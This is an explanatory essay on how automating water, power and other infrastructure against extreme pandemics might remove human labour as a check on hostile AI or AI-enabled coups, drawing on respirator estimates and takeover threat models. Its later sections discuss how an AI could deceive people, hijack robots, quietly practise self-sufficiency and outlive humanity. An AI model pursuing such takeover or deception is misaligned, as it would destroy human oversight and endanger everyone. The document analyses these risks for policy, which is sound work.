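# Pandemic-resilient automation and human labour as a check on AI

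## Why would protecting infrastructure from a pandemic affect the danger from AI?

Pandemic-resilient automation means using remote control, automatic machinery and robots to keep water, power, food and communications going when an outbreak kills workers or keeps them at home. Several analyses of AI risk find some reassurance in the fact that machines still need people to run power stations, make chips and carry out orders. A government that funds infrastructure able to run without those people has a good reason to do so, because they might die in a pandemic, but it may also remove a check on a dangerous AI or on someone using AI to do harm.

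Suppose a town's water utility is preparing for an outbreak far deadlier than COVID-19. On each shift, a small crew at its treatment plant monitors the chemical dosing, tests the water, changes pump seals and drives out to burst mains. The utility puts the controls online so operators can run the plant from home, buys robots to do the repairs, and locks the gates when the outbreak comes.

The robots are speculative, but utilities have already used remote control. During COVID-19, some water operators ran their systems from home while others worked staggered shifts, according to CV Water Counts' *Water Is Essential*, a look back at the first pandemic year. In *Pandemic Resilience Good Practices for Water & Wastewater Utilities* (2022), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suggested that utilities look into letting operators monitor plants by live camera. It also suggested online access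 to SCADA, the software staff use to watch and adjust pumps and valves, so that they could work apart from one another.

Automating water treatment plants would keep water flowing when operators are sick, and operators would not catch the disease from each other in the control room. The plants need certified operators, and early in the COVID-19 outbreak utility leaders named staffing as their biggest worry, as Walton reported for the news site Circle of Blue. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey which found that a third of US water utilities later had staff shortages that affected operations.

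A less obvious drawback of running a plant without staff is that nobody on site can refuse an instruction, notice that something looks wrong, or close a valve by hand. A 2021 incident at Oldsmar, Florida, seemed at the time to show the value of having such a person. Early reports described an intruder who took over a plant computer remotely and raised the lye in the water from about 100 parts per million to 11,100, until an operator noticed and reversed the change. Even then, the city manager, Al Braithwaite, said that acidity alarms would have alerted staff in time, according to ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021). Two years later Braithwaite, who had since left the job, called the incident a "non-event" caused by user error, according to Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023).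 Oldsmar is therefore poor evidence of a foiled attack, but it is better evidence that the plant's safeguards relied on staff to respond to the alarms.

Regulators have written that assumption into rules. The Wisconsin Administrative Code's provisions for unattended water plants call for manual override of every treatment function, standby operators, and a daily visit by an operator to check the plant's operation and security. In a lethal outbreak, the daily visit is one of the exposures the utility would most like to remove, though a person alone in the building runs much less risk than a crew sharing a control room.

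A crew restrains whoever controls the plant in two ways. The first is oversight, because its members see what is going on. The second is dependence, because as long as the plant cannot run without them, whoever wants it to run has to keep them willing to work. Oldsmar is an example of oversight. The argument about AI is mostly concerned with dependence, which creates what is called the labour check, the restraint on an actor who needs the work of people able to refuse, stop or report it. A utility could keep a good deal of oversight, with cameras and an inspector, and still give up the labour check entirely, because the plant would run without the inspector's approval.

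### The argument in steps

1. An extreme pandemic, one both very lethal and very transmissible, threatens basic services mainly through their workers. Pumps do not catch viruses. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research group, describes a spiral in which lost water or power leads to more infections, more infections take away more workers, and the missing workers make further failures likelier. How much this step supports depends on how many people must keep working, and on whether anything short of automation could keep them safe at work.

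2. Automation keeps the services going by taking the exposed workers away. Some kinds of automation do this completely and others leave people somewhere in the loop, so it matters which kind a pandemic programme would buy, and how near such equipment is to working at all.

3. Some accounts of AI catastrophe hold that an AI, or a person misusing one, needs human workers and is weaker for it. One can doubt this from two sides. A hostile AI might not need the workers, or might get them anyway by pay, trickery or force. And people who misuse AI might need far fewer helpers than past tyrants did.

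4. The remedy for the pandemic may therefore weaken a restraint on AI. This follows only if the jobs that the programme automates are jobs on which the dangerous actor depended. It also requires a counterfactual effect, meaning a difference between what happens with the programme and what would have happened without it.

5. If all that holds, one programme lowers one catastrophic risk and raises another, and somebody has to weigh them. The weighing has a complication, since an AI might release the pandemic itself. Infrastructure that survives an outbreak could make that weapon less useful against humanity, or safer for the AI to use.

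Disaster research covers the first two steps and AI safety research covers the third, but few sources connect them. ALLFED says AI makes a pandemic likelier by making engineered pathogens easier to produce, but does not discuss human labour as a restraint on AI. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, the economist Noah Smith worries about both engineered viruses and machines that no longer need people, but treats these as separate dangers. The nearest engineering work is probably *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), on AI and robots in critical infrastructure. It argues for bounded autonomy, with a structured division of work between machine capability and human judgement, because AI systems cope badly with cascading failures and crises outside their training assumptions. This case for oversight rests on reliability, so it would apply even to a perfectly well-meaning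 machine.

Step 4 is likely to be a problem because the two literatures focus on different workers. Mulhall and colleagues study vital workers, the minimum set society needs to function who probably cannot work from home. They concentrate on food, water, energy, telecommunications and the making of protective equipment. Writers on AI risk tend to focus on power plants, data centres and chip factories. The lists overlap on electricity and data centres, whose operators and technicians Mulhall and colleagues count among the staff who are hard to replace. But a programme could automate many other vital jobs, such as those in meat-packing, without automating any work that an AI needs.

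The same step also requires that the automation would not have happened anyway, which is a demanding condition. Outbreaks already push firms to adopt robots. The IMF's *What Pandemics Mean for Robots and Inequality* (2021), using data on 18 industries in 40 countries from 2000 to 2018, found that robot installations per worker rose after SARS, H1N1, MERS and Ebola. Firms also have ordinary profit motives to automate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects "enormous" economic rewards for automating manual labour once AI is advanced enough to design the robots. If waterworks would be automated anyway, pandemic spending would only change when it happens, and perhaps not by much.

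### Protect, move or replace

There are three ways to keep a service going when its workers are in danger, and the argument applies to them very unevenly.

A utility can protect its workers from infection. It can issue pandemic-proof PPE (reusable or powered respirators, plus skin and eye protection) for outbreaks in which disposable masks would fail. It can also clean the air, or house the crew on site and keep the infection out. During COVID-19, some crews lived on site for a month at a time to keep water treatment and the electricity grid running, and the EPA's advice included buying or leasing campers for operators. None of these measures affects the labour check, because the same people do the same work and can still stop work in protest.

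One way to protect infrastructure from a pandemic is remote operation, in which people control equipment from somewhere else. Its effect on human labour as a check on AI is mixed. An operator at home can still refuse an order, and the utility still needs somebody with that operator's skills. But a remote operator knows only what the sensors and cameras show, and acts only through a network connection that someone else might seize or cut. At Oldsmar, officials believed at first that an intruder had come in through remote access, and the city responded by shutting it off.

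Full automation replaces the worker, so that software adjusts the dosing and a machine changes the pump seal. Only this removes the labour check completely, and even then the effect depends on the type of machine. An automatic chlorine doser can only dose chlorine, but a general-purpose robot, which its owner can assign to many different physical tasks, could change the seal this week and work in a chip factory the next. A large stock of such robots would therefore matter well beyond the service that bought them.

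The imagined utility did both of the last two, moving its operators and replacing its repair crew. Such mixtures are likely to be common, which makes "automated" an imprecise description of any real plant.

People who plan for extreme pandemics have so far put most of their effort into protecting workers. Mulhall and colleagues recommend five priorities: mobilising respirators that private firms already own, adapting workplaces and shifts, planning safe housing on site, addressing workers' poverty and legal insecurity, and preparing back-ups in case infrastructure collapses anyway. Automation is not among the five, although their advice on workplaces includes as much teleworking as possible. Such a programme would hardly weaken human labour as a check on AI, which makes the concern somewhat less urgent. But Mulhall and colleagues also find the US supply of adequate respirators far too small,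 and a government that accepted their estimates and doubted it could fill the gap might well consider robots.

### What human labour might restrain

The belief that AI still needs us can reassure people about quite different dangers. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish human extinction from the permanent loss of human influence. They also distinguish an AI that pursues its own aims from people who misuse an AI that works as intended, because these dangers may have different causes and require different safeguards. The distinctions also matter for labour, because an AI pursuing its own aims would need workers for different things than people misusing an AI would.

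Dependence on human labour is most obviously a problem for an AI that wants humans dead. The research group AI Impacts argued that if everyone suddenly died in a society like today's, the AI responsible would probably have doomed itself, because people run the power plants and its processors last only about five to seven years. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, lists operating without human support among four things an AI would have to manage to wipe out humanity. Sceptics cite this dependence as a reason not to worry. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, describes one speaker's version, in which civilisation collapses, the AI dies out with it, and some humans survive.

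Such an AI would need the whole AI production chain: the mines, chip factories, power, networks and data centres that keep AI running and growing, and the work of building and repairing them. Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI forecasting, uses the term self-sufficient AI for AI systems and physical infrastructure that could maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human died. Cotra's test case is a plague. Whether AI meets this definition depends on what people have deployed as well as on what AI can do. If humans still build and maintain the power plants, an AI clever enough to run them may lack the robots to do it when the humans are gone. Pandemic spending could matter to such an AI by paying for some of those robots. An AI alone on Earth would have no use for drinking water fit for people, but robots that can repair a power station are part of the deployment Cotra describes.

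An AI that wants control has an easier task than one that wants to kill everyone, because it can still use human workers. AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity against its will, with or without killing people, and Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could hold power firmly while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* the journalist Timothy B. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything that people do, but he doubts that people would put up with it. Their refusal would be the most basic form of the labour check. The Existential Risk Observatory, replying to RAND, adds that an AI already in control could take as long as it liked to become independent of human labour, so its need for workers might delay the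 killing without preventing the loss of control.

The last actor is a person. Misuse covers people who use AI to seize power or to cause mass harm, and the labour check bears mainly on those who want power, since ruling takes more hands than killing does. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the observation that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and a broad workforce, any of whom may balk. Its authors fear that AI workers loyal to one leader would end this reliance and leave strikes and civil disobedience without effect. (*Gradual Disempowerment*, also from 2025, describes a slower danger in which people lose influence with no hostile actor at all, and so with nobody for a strike to restrain.)

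A would-be ruler has to keep the city alive in order to rule it, so a water crew that can walk out has some leverage. Once robots can do the repairs and software can do the dosing, the crew loses that leverage and does not regain it when the outbreak ends.

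## How many people must keep working through a lethal pandemic, and how can they be kept at work?

If a government could keep its water crews healthy and willing to work during a lethal pandemic, it would have little reason to replace them with robots. Whether it could keep essential workers on the job depends on how many the country needs in the worst months, how many of them it can protect, and whether those it protects would come to work.

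### How missing workers become a collapse

In a severe outbreak, many of the missing workers might not be ill. *Models for managing the impact of an epidemic* (2015) lists sick relatives, quarantine, closed schools, disrupted public transport and low morale as other causes of staff shortages in an influenza pandemic. Fear of infection can also reduce production. Mulhall and colleagues cite the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, when such fear was largely responsible for a fall in rice yields of 12% across Liberia and up to 25% in the worst-hit districts. No modern economy has been through an extreme pandemic. Ebola killed a large share of the people it infected, but it infected relatively few. COVID-19 was far more widespread and much less lethal, and it still left food producers, waterworks and power companies short of staff.

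The shortages would also spread from one service to another, and electricity is probably the worst place for them to start. Grid operators work close together in control rooms, where a single infection can send a whole shift into quarantine. An energy company without a plan for this could run out of operators in a few weeks, according to Mulhall and colleagues, and if the power fails, every other vital service eventually fails too. Telephone and internet networks can run on generators, but only while they have fuel, and network operators without priority delivery contracts may not get any. Once the networks go down, people who were working safely from home have to stop working or come in.

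Losing water makes the outbreak worse, because people without it cannot easily wash their hands or stay indoors. Mulhall and colleagues cite an estimate that a full ban on utility disconnections during COVID-19 could have cut infections by 9% and deaths by 15%. That estimate covers disconnections of individual households, so the failure of a whole city's water supply would presumably do far more harm.

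How many absences a service can survive is unclear. *Essential Workers Need Essential Protection*, an essay by three researchers in The Latecomer, suggests asking how likely each sector is to fail if 20%, 50% or 70% of its staff are away for one, three or six months. The answer would depend partly on how automated the sector already is. Mulhall and colleagues compare the number of workers the country needs with the number of respirators it could find for them, but they do not estimate how many absences each sector could survive.

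### Wildfire and Stealth

Two kinds of disease could empty workplaces, and *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) calls them "Wildfire" and "Stealth". Wildfire is a lethal respiratory disease so contagious that most essential workers catch it even while everyone else stays at home. Stealth spreads widely with mild symptoms or none, then disables or kills people years later, rather like a fast-spreading HIV.

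Gopal and colleagues define a Wildfire disease as one in which each case infects more than 5.5 others in a population without immunity, and more than 20% of cases die. The first threshold comes from the Omicron variant of COVID-19, which spread despite China's lockdowns. The second is closer to a guess. In the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003, which killed about 10% of patients, some families threatened to disown nurses who went to work, but most health workers carried on. Gopal and colleagues therefore doubled that death rate, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how lethal a disease must be before too many workers stay at home.

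Smallpox is the only historical disease they consider a serious candidate for Wildfire, and they put the chance of a natural one at no more than 0.1% a year. They worry much more about deliberate release. If the blueprint for such a virus were public, they estimate the yearly risk at between 1.4% and 22.2%. They derived that range from a count of one to four past mass murderers who had, or could have acquired, the laboratory skills, so it deserves little weight as a forecast. Their co-author Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist, had already warned in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) of a future in which thousands of people could release new pandemics. The defensive part of that work aims, like the later paper, to keep food, water, power and law enforcement going by giving every essential worker adequate protective equipment.

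A Wildfire disease could bring down services even where the real risk of infection was low, because workers act on the risk they perceive. Gopal and colleagues think workers might stay away even while case numbers were falling. With a Stealth disease, people who feel well see no reason to wear a respirator, and by the time they fall ill it is too late for one to help. The proposed defence is to sequence genetic material from sewage and aircraft waste, look for anything growing exponentially, and then persuade the public that the threat is real.

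For either disease, Gopal and colleagues would first protect the people who supply food, water, power and law enforcement. They would then protect those who make spare parts and do repairs, whose absence starts to matter after weeks or months. They put health workers last, reasoning that most people would survive for a while without hospitals but everyone needs water.

### Counting the workers and the respirators

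Mulhall and colleagues tried to quantify the problem for the United States using a Monte Carlo simulation, a method suited to calculations whose inputs are all uncertain. The modeller gives each input a range of values, and the computer repeatedly picks a random value from each range and calculates the answer. The spread of the answers shows how uncertain the result is. Mulhall and colleagues looked only at the first three months of a pandemic because they thought the country could use that time to make more equipment and then restore other services.

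Mulhall and colleagues started from the 55 million Americans who counted as essential workers under executive orders during COVID-19. That is far more than the country needs to survive, and the federal government's list even included clergy, as The Latecomer notes. The researchers assumed that between 25% and 82% of the 55 million were vital workers. The upper figure, about 45 million people, includes all agricultural and health workers and roughly 40% of those in industry, services and the military.

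The lower figure is more informative because it shows what a stripped-down economy might look like, with restaurants and shops closed, people having food delivered, and hospitals postponing non-urgent care.

| Work that continues | Share of workforce kept | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Food and agriculture | All except services, shops and textiles | 5.7 million |
| Health care | 20% | 3.3 million |
| Communications | 50% | 1.6 million |
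| Transport, warehousing and delivery | 20% | 0.79 million |
| Industrial, commercial and residential facilities | 10% | 0.68 million |
| Energy | 50% | 0.66 million |
| Law enforcement by the military | 20% of military personnel | 0.57 million |
| Emergency services | 20% | 0.37 million |
| Other critical manufacturing | 10% | 0.18 million |
| Water | 100% | 0.11 million |
| Chemicals | 20% | 0.054 million |
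| Protective equipment | 100% | 0.017 million |

These add up to about 14 million people. Most of the percentages are round numbers chosen by judgement, and at least one row looks odd. The same paper elsewhere gives the whole US telecommunications workforce as 250,000, so the 1.6 million in that row must come from a much broader category. The proportions are still useful. Food and health care account for nearly two-thirds of the total, and water for less than 1%. Automating every waterworks in a country would barely reduce the number of people it must protect, although each water worker may be very hard to replace. Energy and communications, where the work overlaps most with what an AI would need, make up about a sixth.

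The simulation gives a central estimate of 27 million vital workers, with a 90% interval of 14 to 48 million. People who work outdoors or alone might manage with N95 masks, the usual disposable respirators. The rest would need pandemic-proof PPE, because N95s leak. Gopal and colleagues cite tests in which the masks blocked 79–90% of coronavirus particles when people wore them correctly, and as little as 57% when they did not. Allowing for some replacements, Mulhall and colleagues estimate that 33 million respirators would be needed (16 to 65 million).

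National, military and hospital stockpiles hold about 1.5 million respirators. Including those held by manufacturers, retailers and private workplaces, the total is 7.1 million (4.2 to 12 million). Private firms already use about 4.8 million of these, all elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber-like masks with replaceable filters. Mulhall and colleagues extrapolated the 4.8 million from a survey, assuming one to four masks for each employee who uses them.

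The shortage looks real, even if its size is very uncertain. Even the low end of the interval for demand, 16 million, exceeds the high end for supply, 12 million. But making and delivering more protective equipment would take only about 270,000 respirators, which the national stockpile of roughly 440,000 could probably cover. The United States could then keep its respirator factories open while most other workers waited for respirators.

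### What happened in each sector during COVID-19

The evidence about particular workplaces comes from a literature review and eight expert interviews, and most of it concerns COVID-19. Meat plants did worst, with US processing falling by as much as 40%, because workers stand close together on the line and shout over the noise, which puts more virus into the air. Farm workers often travel to work together and have no sick pay, so an outbreak can spread through a team even when the work is outdoors. *Making Sense of the Robotized Pandemic Response* (2020) describes similar trouble for Canadian producers, with sick assembly-line workers, missing migrant harvesters and distancing rules that limited how many people could be on site. Even so, total US agricultural output fell by only 2.6% in 2020.

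The main weakness at water utilities was a shortage of skilled workers. About 40% had difficulty hiring, and operators, technicians and drivers were the hardest to find. Most data centres had trouble keeping operators and technicians both before and during the pandemic. Human error contributed to more than 70% of the data-centre outages in one survey, and tired, short-handed crews make more errors. Nuclear power stations must refuel every 18 to 24 months, which brings hundreds of specialists together in close quarters. During a pandemic, refuelling is hard to do safely and hard to postpone for long.

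None of these services collapsed during COVID-19. The evidence shows where staff shortages cause problems first, but it cannot show what would happen if a third of infected workers died. Mulhall and colleagues call their study an initial analysis and say more work is needed on logistics, health care, fuel extraction and refining, and food delivery to huge numbers of people sheltering at home. Because the study covers only three months, it also leaves out most of the workers who make spare parts, whom Gopal and colleagues expect to become essential within weeks or months. A longer pandemic would need a larger workforce than the simulation suggests.

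Mulhall and colleagues' revised preprint, posted in April 2026, reaches the same conclusion about the shortage, but broadens the first of the five priorities from mobilising privately owned respirators to improving the supply through redistribution, repurposing and prioritisation. Automation is still not on the list. Its absence is weak evidence against automation, because the priorities are for countries that are underprepared when the outbreak comes, and nobody can automate a power station in three months.

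### What it would cost to close the gap

Subtracting 7.1 million respirators from 33 million leaves 25.9 million to buy. Mulhall and colleagues put the price of an elastomeric respirator at $25 to $50, so these would cost $0.65 billion to $1.3 billion. The total excludes fit testing, spare filters, storage, distribution, and protection for skin and eyes. It also assumes that the government could collect every suitable mask from private firms in time. The total is less than $50 for each of the 27 million vital workers, far below the price of any robot that could do their jobs.

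The calculation depends on whether elastomeric respirators are good enough, and experts disagree about that. Mulhall and colleagues count them as pandemic-proof. Gopal and colleagues doubt that most users would get even a tenfold reduction in risk, because the masks must seal tightly against the face and nobody could fit-test millions of workers in a crisis. They also cite evidence that tightly sealing masks gave more than 90% of people skin reactions or headaches when worn for long periods. They favour powered respirators, in which a fan blows filtered air over the face so that air leaks out rather than in. Breathing only this filtered air would cut the risk nearly 10,000-fold.

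At the $1,000 to $2,000 that Mulhall and colleagues give for a powered unit, the same 25.9 million respirators would cost about $26 billion to $52 billion, forty times as much. The total would be higher still, because most of the 7.1 million respirators already available are elastomeric and would no longer count. The Latecomer puts worldwide sales of powered respirators at about 2 million a year, so the order would equal about 13 years of current sales. Gopal and colleagues hope for a design at about $200, which would cut the bill to roughly $5 billion. One start-up claims to have built a unit for $300 but has not found enough buyers to bring it to market.

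How well a mask seals therefore affects the price far more than the uncertainty about how many workers are vital. Researchers could test the seal fairly cheaply by giving ordinary workers elastomeric masks with a few minutes' instruction and measuring the leaks over a full shift. If the masks sealed well, the financial case for pandemic automation would be very weak.

Several organisations are pressing the US government to buy reusable respirators. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) recommended a federal stockpile large enough for essential workers, and repeated the case for stockpiling in *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk During Emergencies* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* proposes that organisations receiving federal preparedness money keep at least one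 respirator for every critical employee. The national stockpile's exact contents are not public, but the Center believes it relies heavily on disposable masks, according to Founders Pledge. Founders Pledge, a charity adviser, made a $539,800 grant to support the Center's lobbying.

### Clean air, housing and the four pillars

Workers have to take their respirators off to eat and sleep. Cleaner air would protect them at those times, and would also help workers whose respirators fit badly. Mulhall and colleagues think vital workplaces would need at least ten times as much clean air per person as ASHRAE 241, an American engineering standard for controlling airborne infection, provides for.

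Equipping workplaces to that level after an outbreak began would take too long. In *Emergency Deployment of In-Room Air Filtration Systems for Pandemic Resilience*, Ng, Scott and colleagues (2025) modelled how fast the world could produce improvised filters, mainly Corsi-Rosenthal boxes, which people build from a household fan and ordinary air filters. They found that full global coverage would take about five years. Northern America and parts of Europe could come close within a year, but that is still much longer than the three months that Mulhall and colleagues worry about. Upgrading central ventilation would not help much either, because existing fans and ducts limit the airflow.

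Germicidal lamps may be more promising if building owners install them before a pandemic. Gopal and colleagues report that far-UVC, a short-wavelength ultraviolet light, can inactivate 90% of airborne viruses within a minute at exposures that North American workplaces already allow. They want more research on whether stronger doses are safe. They also describe a 1940s trial in which ultraviolet lamps in schools helped suppress infections but worked much less well when the children travelled on buses without lamps. Similarly, a power company could make its control room very safe and still have operators catch the disease on the way home.

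Housing the crew on site avoids the commute. Some utilities that did this during COVID-19 had a replacement crew quarantine at home before swapping places with the first. This suits a control room with a few dozen operators but is much harder to imagine for 5.7 million food workers. Migrant farm workers in crowded, unsanitary employer housing had more infections and more preventable deaths. Mulhall and colleagues say that on-site housing would need generous pay, strict quality standards and protection against exploitation. They also recommend sharing tasks among existing staff at the peak of an epidemic instead of hiring new people, because newcomers bring infections in. They cite a finding that task sharing could double the available labour.

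Because each measure has gaps, some biosecurity researchers want to combine them. The "four pillars" plan for biodefence combines protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out or kill them, early detection, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines. Its supporters think elastomeric respirators usually cut the wearer's exposure at least a hundredfold, and that 30 million of them would cost the United States less than $500 million. Early detection addresses the Stealth scenario, and the protected buildings give people somewhere to take their respirators off.

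The combination still has limits. A mask that gives a hundredfold reduction works best when both people in a room wear one, so it may be inadequate against an organism that lives in soil or dust. Vaccines would probably come too late for the first wave. Developing COVID-19 vaccines and delivering them to a billion people took 586 days, as Gopal and colleagues note, whereas Omicron infected about a quarter of North Americans within 100 days of its discovery. The four pillars also leave out automation, and all assume that people will go to work.

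### The case for automation

The best argument for automation is that workers might refuse to come in, however well their employer equips them, because they fear infecting their families. Gopal and colleagues expect stories of people who took the virus home and killed their families to circulate "no matter the level of protection". A respirator that works 99.99% of the time would still fail for some of 27 million people, and news of those failures would spread. A worker with children at home might reasonably decide to stay there and assume the electricity grid can run without them.

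This is plausible, but the evidence is thin and mixed. Liberian farmers stayed out of their fields during Ebola, while most health workers kept working during SARS. Health workers may be unusual, though, because they chose a job that involves sick people. Nobody seems to know what meat packers or line technicians would do if the disease killed 30% of the people who caught it. Gopal and colleagues list how fatality relates to willingness to work as one of their key open questions. High pay, family housing and priority access to good equipment might persuade enough people to work, especially in water and power, which need few workers.

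Gopal and colleagues support modest automation. They think people need no special protection if they work alone and enter a room only when nobody else has been in it for four to six hours. "Increased automation" can therefore reduce the number of respirators a country needs. A water plant could get this benefit by automating enough routine work that one operator can cover a shift alone. It could keep that operator, which matters a great deal for whether people remain a check on AI.

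Automation has another advantage against a Stealth disease, though Gopal and colleagues do not state it explicitly. Respirators, air filters and on-site housing all depend on someone noticing the outbreak and persuading workers to act. Equipment that already runs with fewer people gives some protection even if nobody notices the outbreak until workers start to fall ill years later.

Robotics researchers also wanted machines in place early, because a reliable robot takes years to develop and hospital staff have no time to learn to use one during a surge. In July 2020, more than forty engineers, clinicians and emergency responders met online to discuss what robots could do in outbreaks. Their report, *The Role of Robotics in Infectious Disease Crises* (Hager, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), cites a count of 203 uses of robots against COVID-19, of which only 13 were for new missions. For the other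 190, robots that could do the job already existed.

Hager and colleagues report that caches of robots stored for emergencies have historically failed, because the machines soon become outdated and nobody maintains them or trains on them. They recommend incentives for public agencies to adopt adaptable robots for everyday work, so that the machines are running and staff know how to use them when a crisis comes. Many of the disinfection robots that hospitals used against COVID-19 were available because hospitals had kept using them against ordinary infections after Ebola prompted their development.

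The workshop was mostly about health care, and its recommendations put hospitals and medical supply chains first, so it offers less support for automating power stations or farms. But according to its report, packing plants, distribution centres and rubbish collection could do very little remotely in 2020 and had to rely on masks, distancing and disinfection. Vital workers are most numerous and most exposed in jobs like these, so better robots would help most there in a pandemic.

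The advice to use robots every day also makes pandemic automation a bigger decision than buying respirators, which can sit in a warehouse for years without affecting anyone's job. To be dependable in an outbreak, a robot has to be doing some of the workers' jobs already, so it may displace them even if the pandemic never comes.

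## Does a hostile AI need human workers, and could it get them anyway?

Replacing vital workers with robots weakens human labour as a check on AI only if a hostile AI would otherwise need those workers. An AI that plans to outlive humanity needs them most, because it must eventually replace every worker it relies on.

### What an AI would have to do without people

In January 2026, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", a term so loose that people were already arguing about whether AI had reached it. A self-sufficient AI could keep running and copying itself with no humans alive, which would require it to do several kinds of work.

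The most urgent task is repair. Chips, power lines and buildings all wear out, so the AI would need swarms of robots just to avoid shutting down, and those robots would also have to keep the power stations running. The next task is growth. At first, the AI could compress itself into smaller models so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once such savings ran out, it would have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power stations. In the long run it would also have to cope with scarce materials, heat and pollution from its own industry, and geomagnetic storms, which are disturbances from the Sun that can damage power grids. Cotra expects all this to eventually require science far beyond what humans know.

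A hostile AI would not need every one of these abilities on the day it acted. If it could keep its power stations and data centres going for fifty years, it would have that long to work out how to make new chips. Repair and power are therefore the parts of the definition that matter most to whether an AI could keep running after killing everyone. They are also the parts that a pandemic-proof electricity grid would come closest to providing.

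Even an AI with the necessary skills could fail if it had too few robots when the technicians died and too little time to build more before the power went off, though Cotra allows that it might find a creative way round this. She also expects companies to automate the AI production chain as fast as they can once AI can do the work. There would then be a period when robots did most of the work and nobody, possibly including the AI, was sure whether the few remaining people were replaceable.

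Lee, in Cotra and Lee's interview, thinks those last jobs will be very hard to automate because they are scattered. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone would still have to be there for the other 1%. He also thinks much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten. He says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by reading and by trial and error. Her replies are reasonable, but trial and error is much easier while the grid is running and spare parts are arriving, so a hostile AI would have reason to practise before it killed anyone.

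### Would killing everyone be suicide?

This need for practice is central to AI Impacts' argument that an AI that killed everyone today would probably kill itself too. Each step in making advanced chips depends on a few firms in different parts of the world, whose engineers pass on much of what they know through apprenticeship. Other organisations have struggled to copy this expertise.

A very capable AI might be able to rebuild the whole supply chain by itself. AI Impacts accepts this but points out that the AI would be risking its future on untested skills. Robots with perfect hands would not guarantee success, since most humans have good hands and cannot make a processor. The AI could test its skills in advance, but people would notice it making chips or maintaining its own power grid much more easily than lying about its goals. It could also keep the experts alive and use force or persuasion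 to get their help until it had learned their jobs. But it would then have to win over all the relevant people across the world, which is harder than winning over a few people of its choosing.

Dependence on human workers would not deter an AI, or a person, who wants everyone dead and does not care what happens afterwards. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seek power in the first place. This is a fair answer about power-seeking AI, but it does not rule out an AI that would kill everyone and die as a result, and AI Impacts acknowledges that some humans commit murder-suicide.

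The reply about testing looks weaker than the others. It assumes that the AI would have to practise against people's wishes, when people may well ask it to practise. A government that wanted its power stations to keep running through an extreme pandemic would sensibly hold drills in which software and robots operated them for weeks with nobody on site. Those drills would show an AI much of what it needed to know about surviving without people. AI Impacts does imagine humans asking an AI to test whether it can recreate itself, for instance by designing self-replicating spacecraft, and calls this an obviously dangerous request, but a pandemic drill would seem like a sensible precaution.

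One reader commented under the post that it overstates the AI's difficulties because it never considers them from the AI's side, and so misses "obvious partial mitigations". The comment does not list any, but there are some. If each processor lasts five years, a hostile AI that ran only 1% of the world's processors at a time and kept the rest as spares would in theory have enough for 500 years. Chips deteriorate in storage, so the real figure would be much lower, but the AI would probably run into some other problem before it ran out of chips. It could draw power from existing solar panels, which last for decades, and make new chips by methods too slow and wasteful for any company to consider. But it would need robots to swap the processors, clean the panels and run the machines, so these mitigations only help an AI that already has robots.

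Researchers at RAND came to a similar view of present-day AI by asking whether it could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change. Their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists four capabilities that the AI would require, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*:

- the objective of causing extinction
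- the ability to integrate with key cyber-physical systems, meaning machinery under computer control
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into taking actions, and to avoid detection.

Vermeer, who led the work, wrote in Scientific American that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of the four.

The last two both concern labour. The AI needs people's help while it prepares, and then it has to manage without them. A pandemic shows why that change would be difficult. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, without the people who had run its power stations. By that point, according to the RAND report, the infrastructure it currently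 depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The researchers still could not rule the scenario out, and their reason for doubting it would no longer hold if the infrastructure could run without people.

### Getting the robots first

An AI trying to outlive humanity would be better off with a large robot workforce in place before it acted. Building one in secret would risk discovery when the AI was easiest to stop. But it might not have to build one, because companies have their own reasons to fill factories and power stations with robots, and the AI could wait until they had done so.

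Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving as bodies for an adversary, such as a hostile state or a rogue AI. The adversary might take control of many robots at once by exploiting a vulnerability they share. Their count includes driverless cars and drones, which can do a lot of damage but can't do repairs such as changing a pump seal. For an AI that needs to maintain a power station, the much smaller number of general-purpose robots is more relevant.

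Vermeer and colleagues also point out that, after an attack by hijacked robots, people trained to repair the infrastructure might be scarce because robots had taken over their work. The same automation could therefore let a hostile AI do physical damage and leave people less able to recover from it. A utility could avoid much of the second problem by keeping its repair crew in practice, though a crew that mostly watches robots may not stay skilled for long.

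Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might arrive before robots that can replace human workers. One speaker quoted in *Why They Disagree* expects it to come before AI that is robust enough to sustain itself, and finds this reassuring. If the speaker is right, though, there will be a period when AI could outwit people but still needed them to keep running. During that period, a hostile AI would have good reason to leave people alive and at work.

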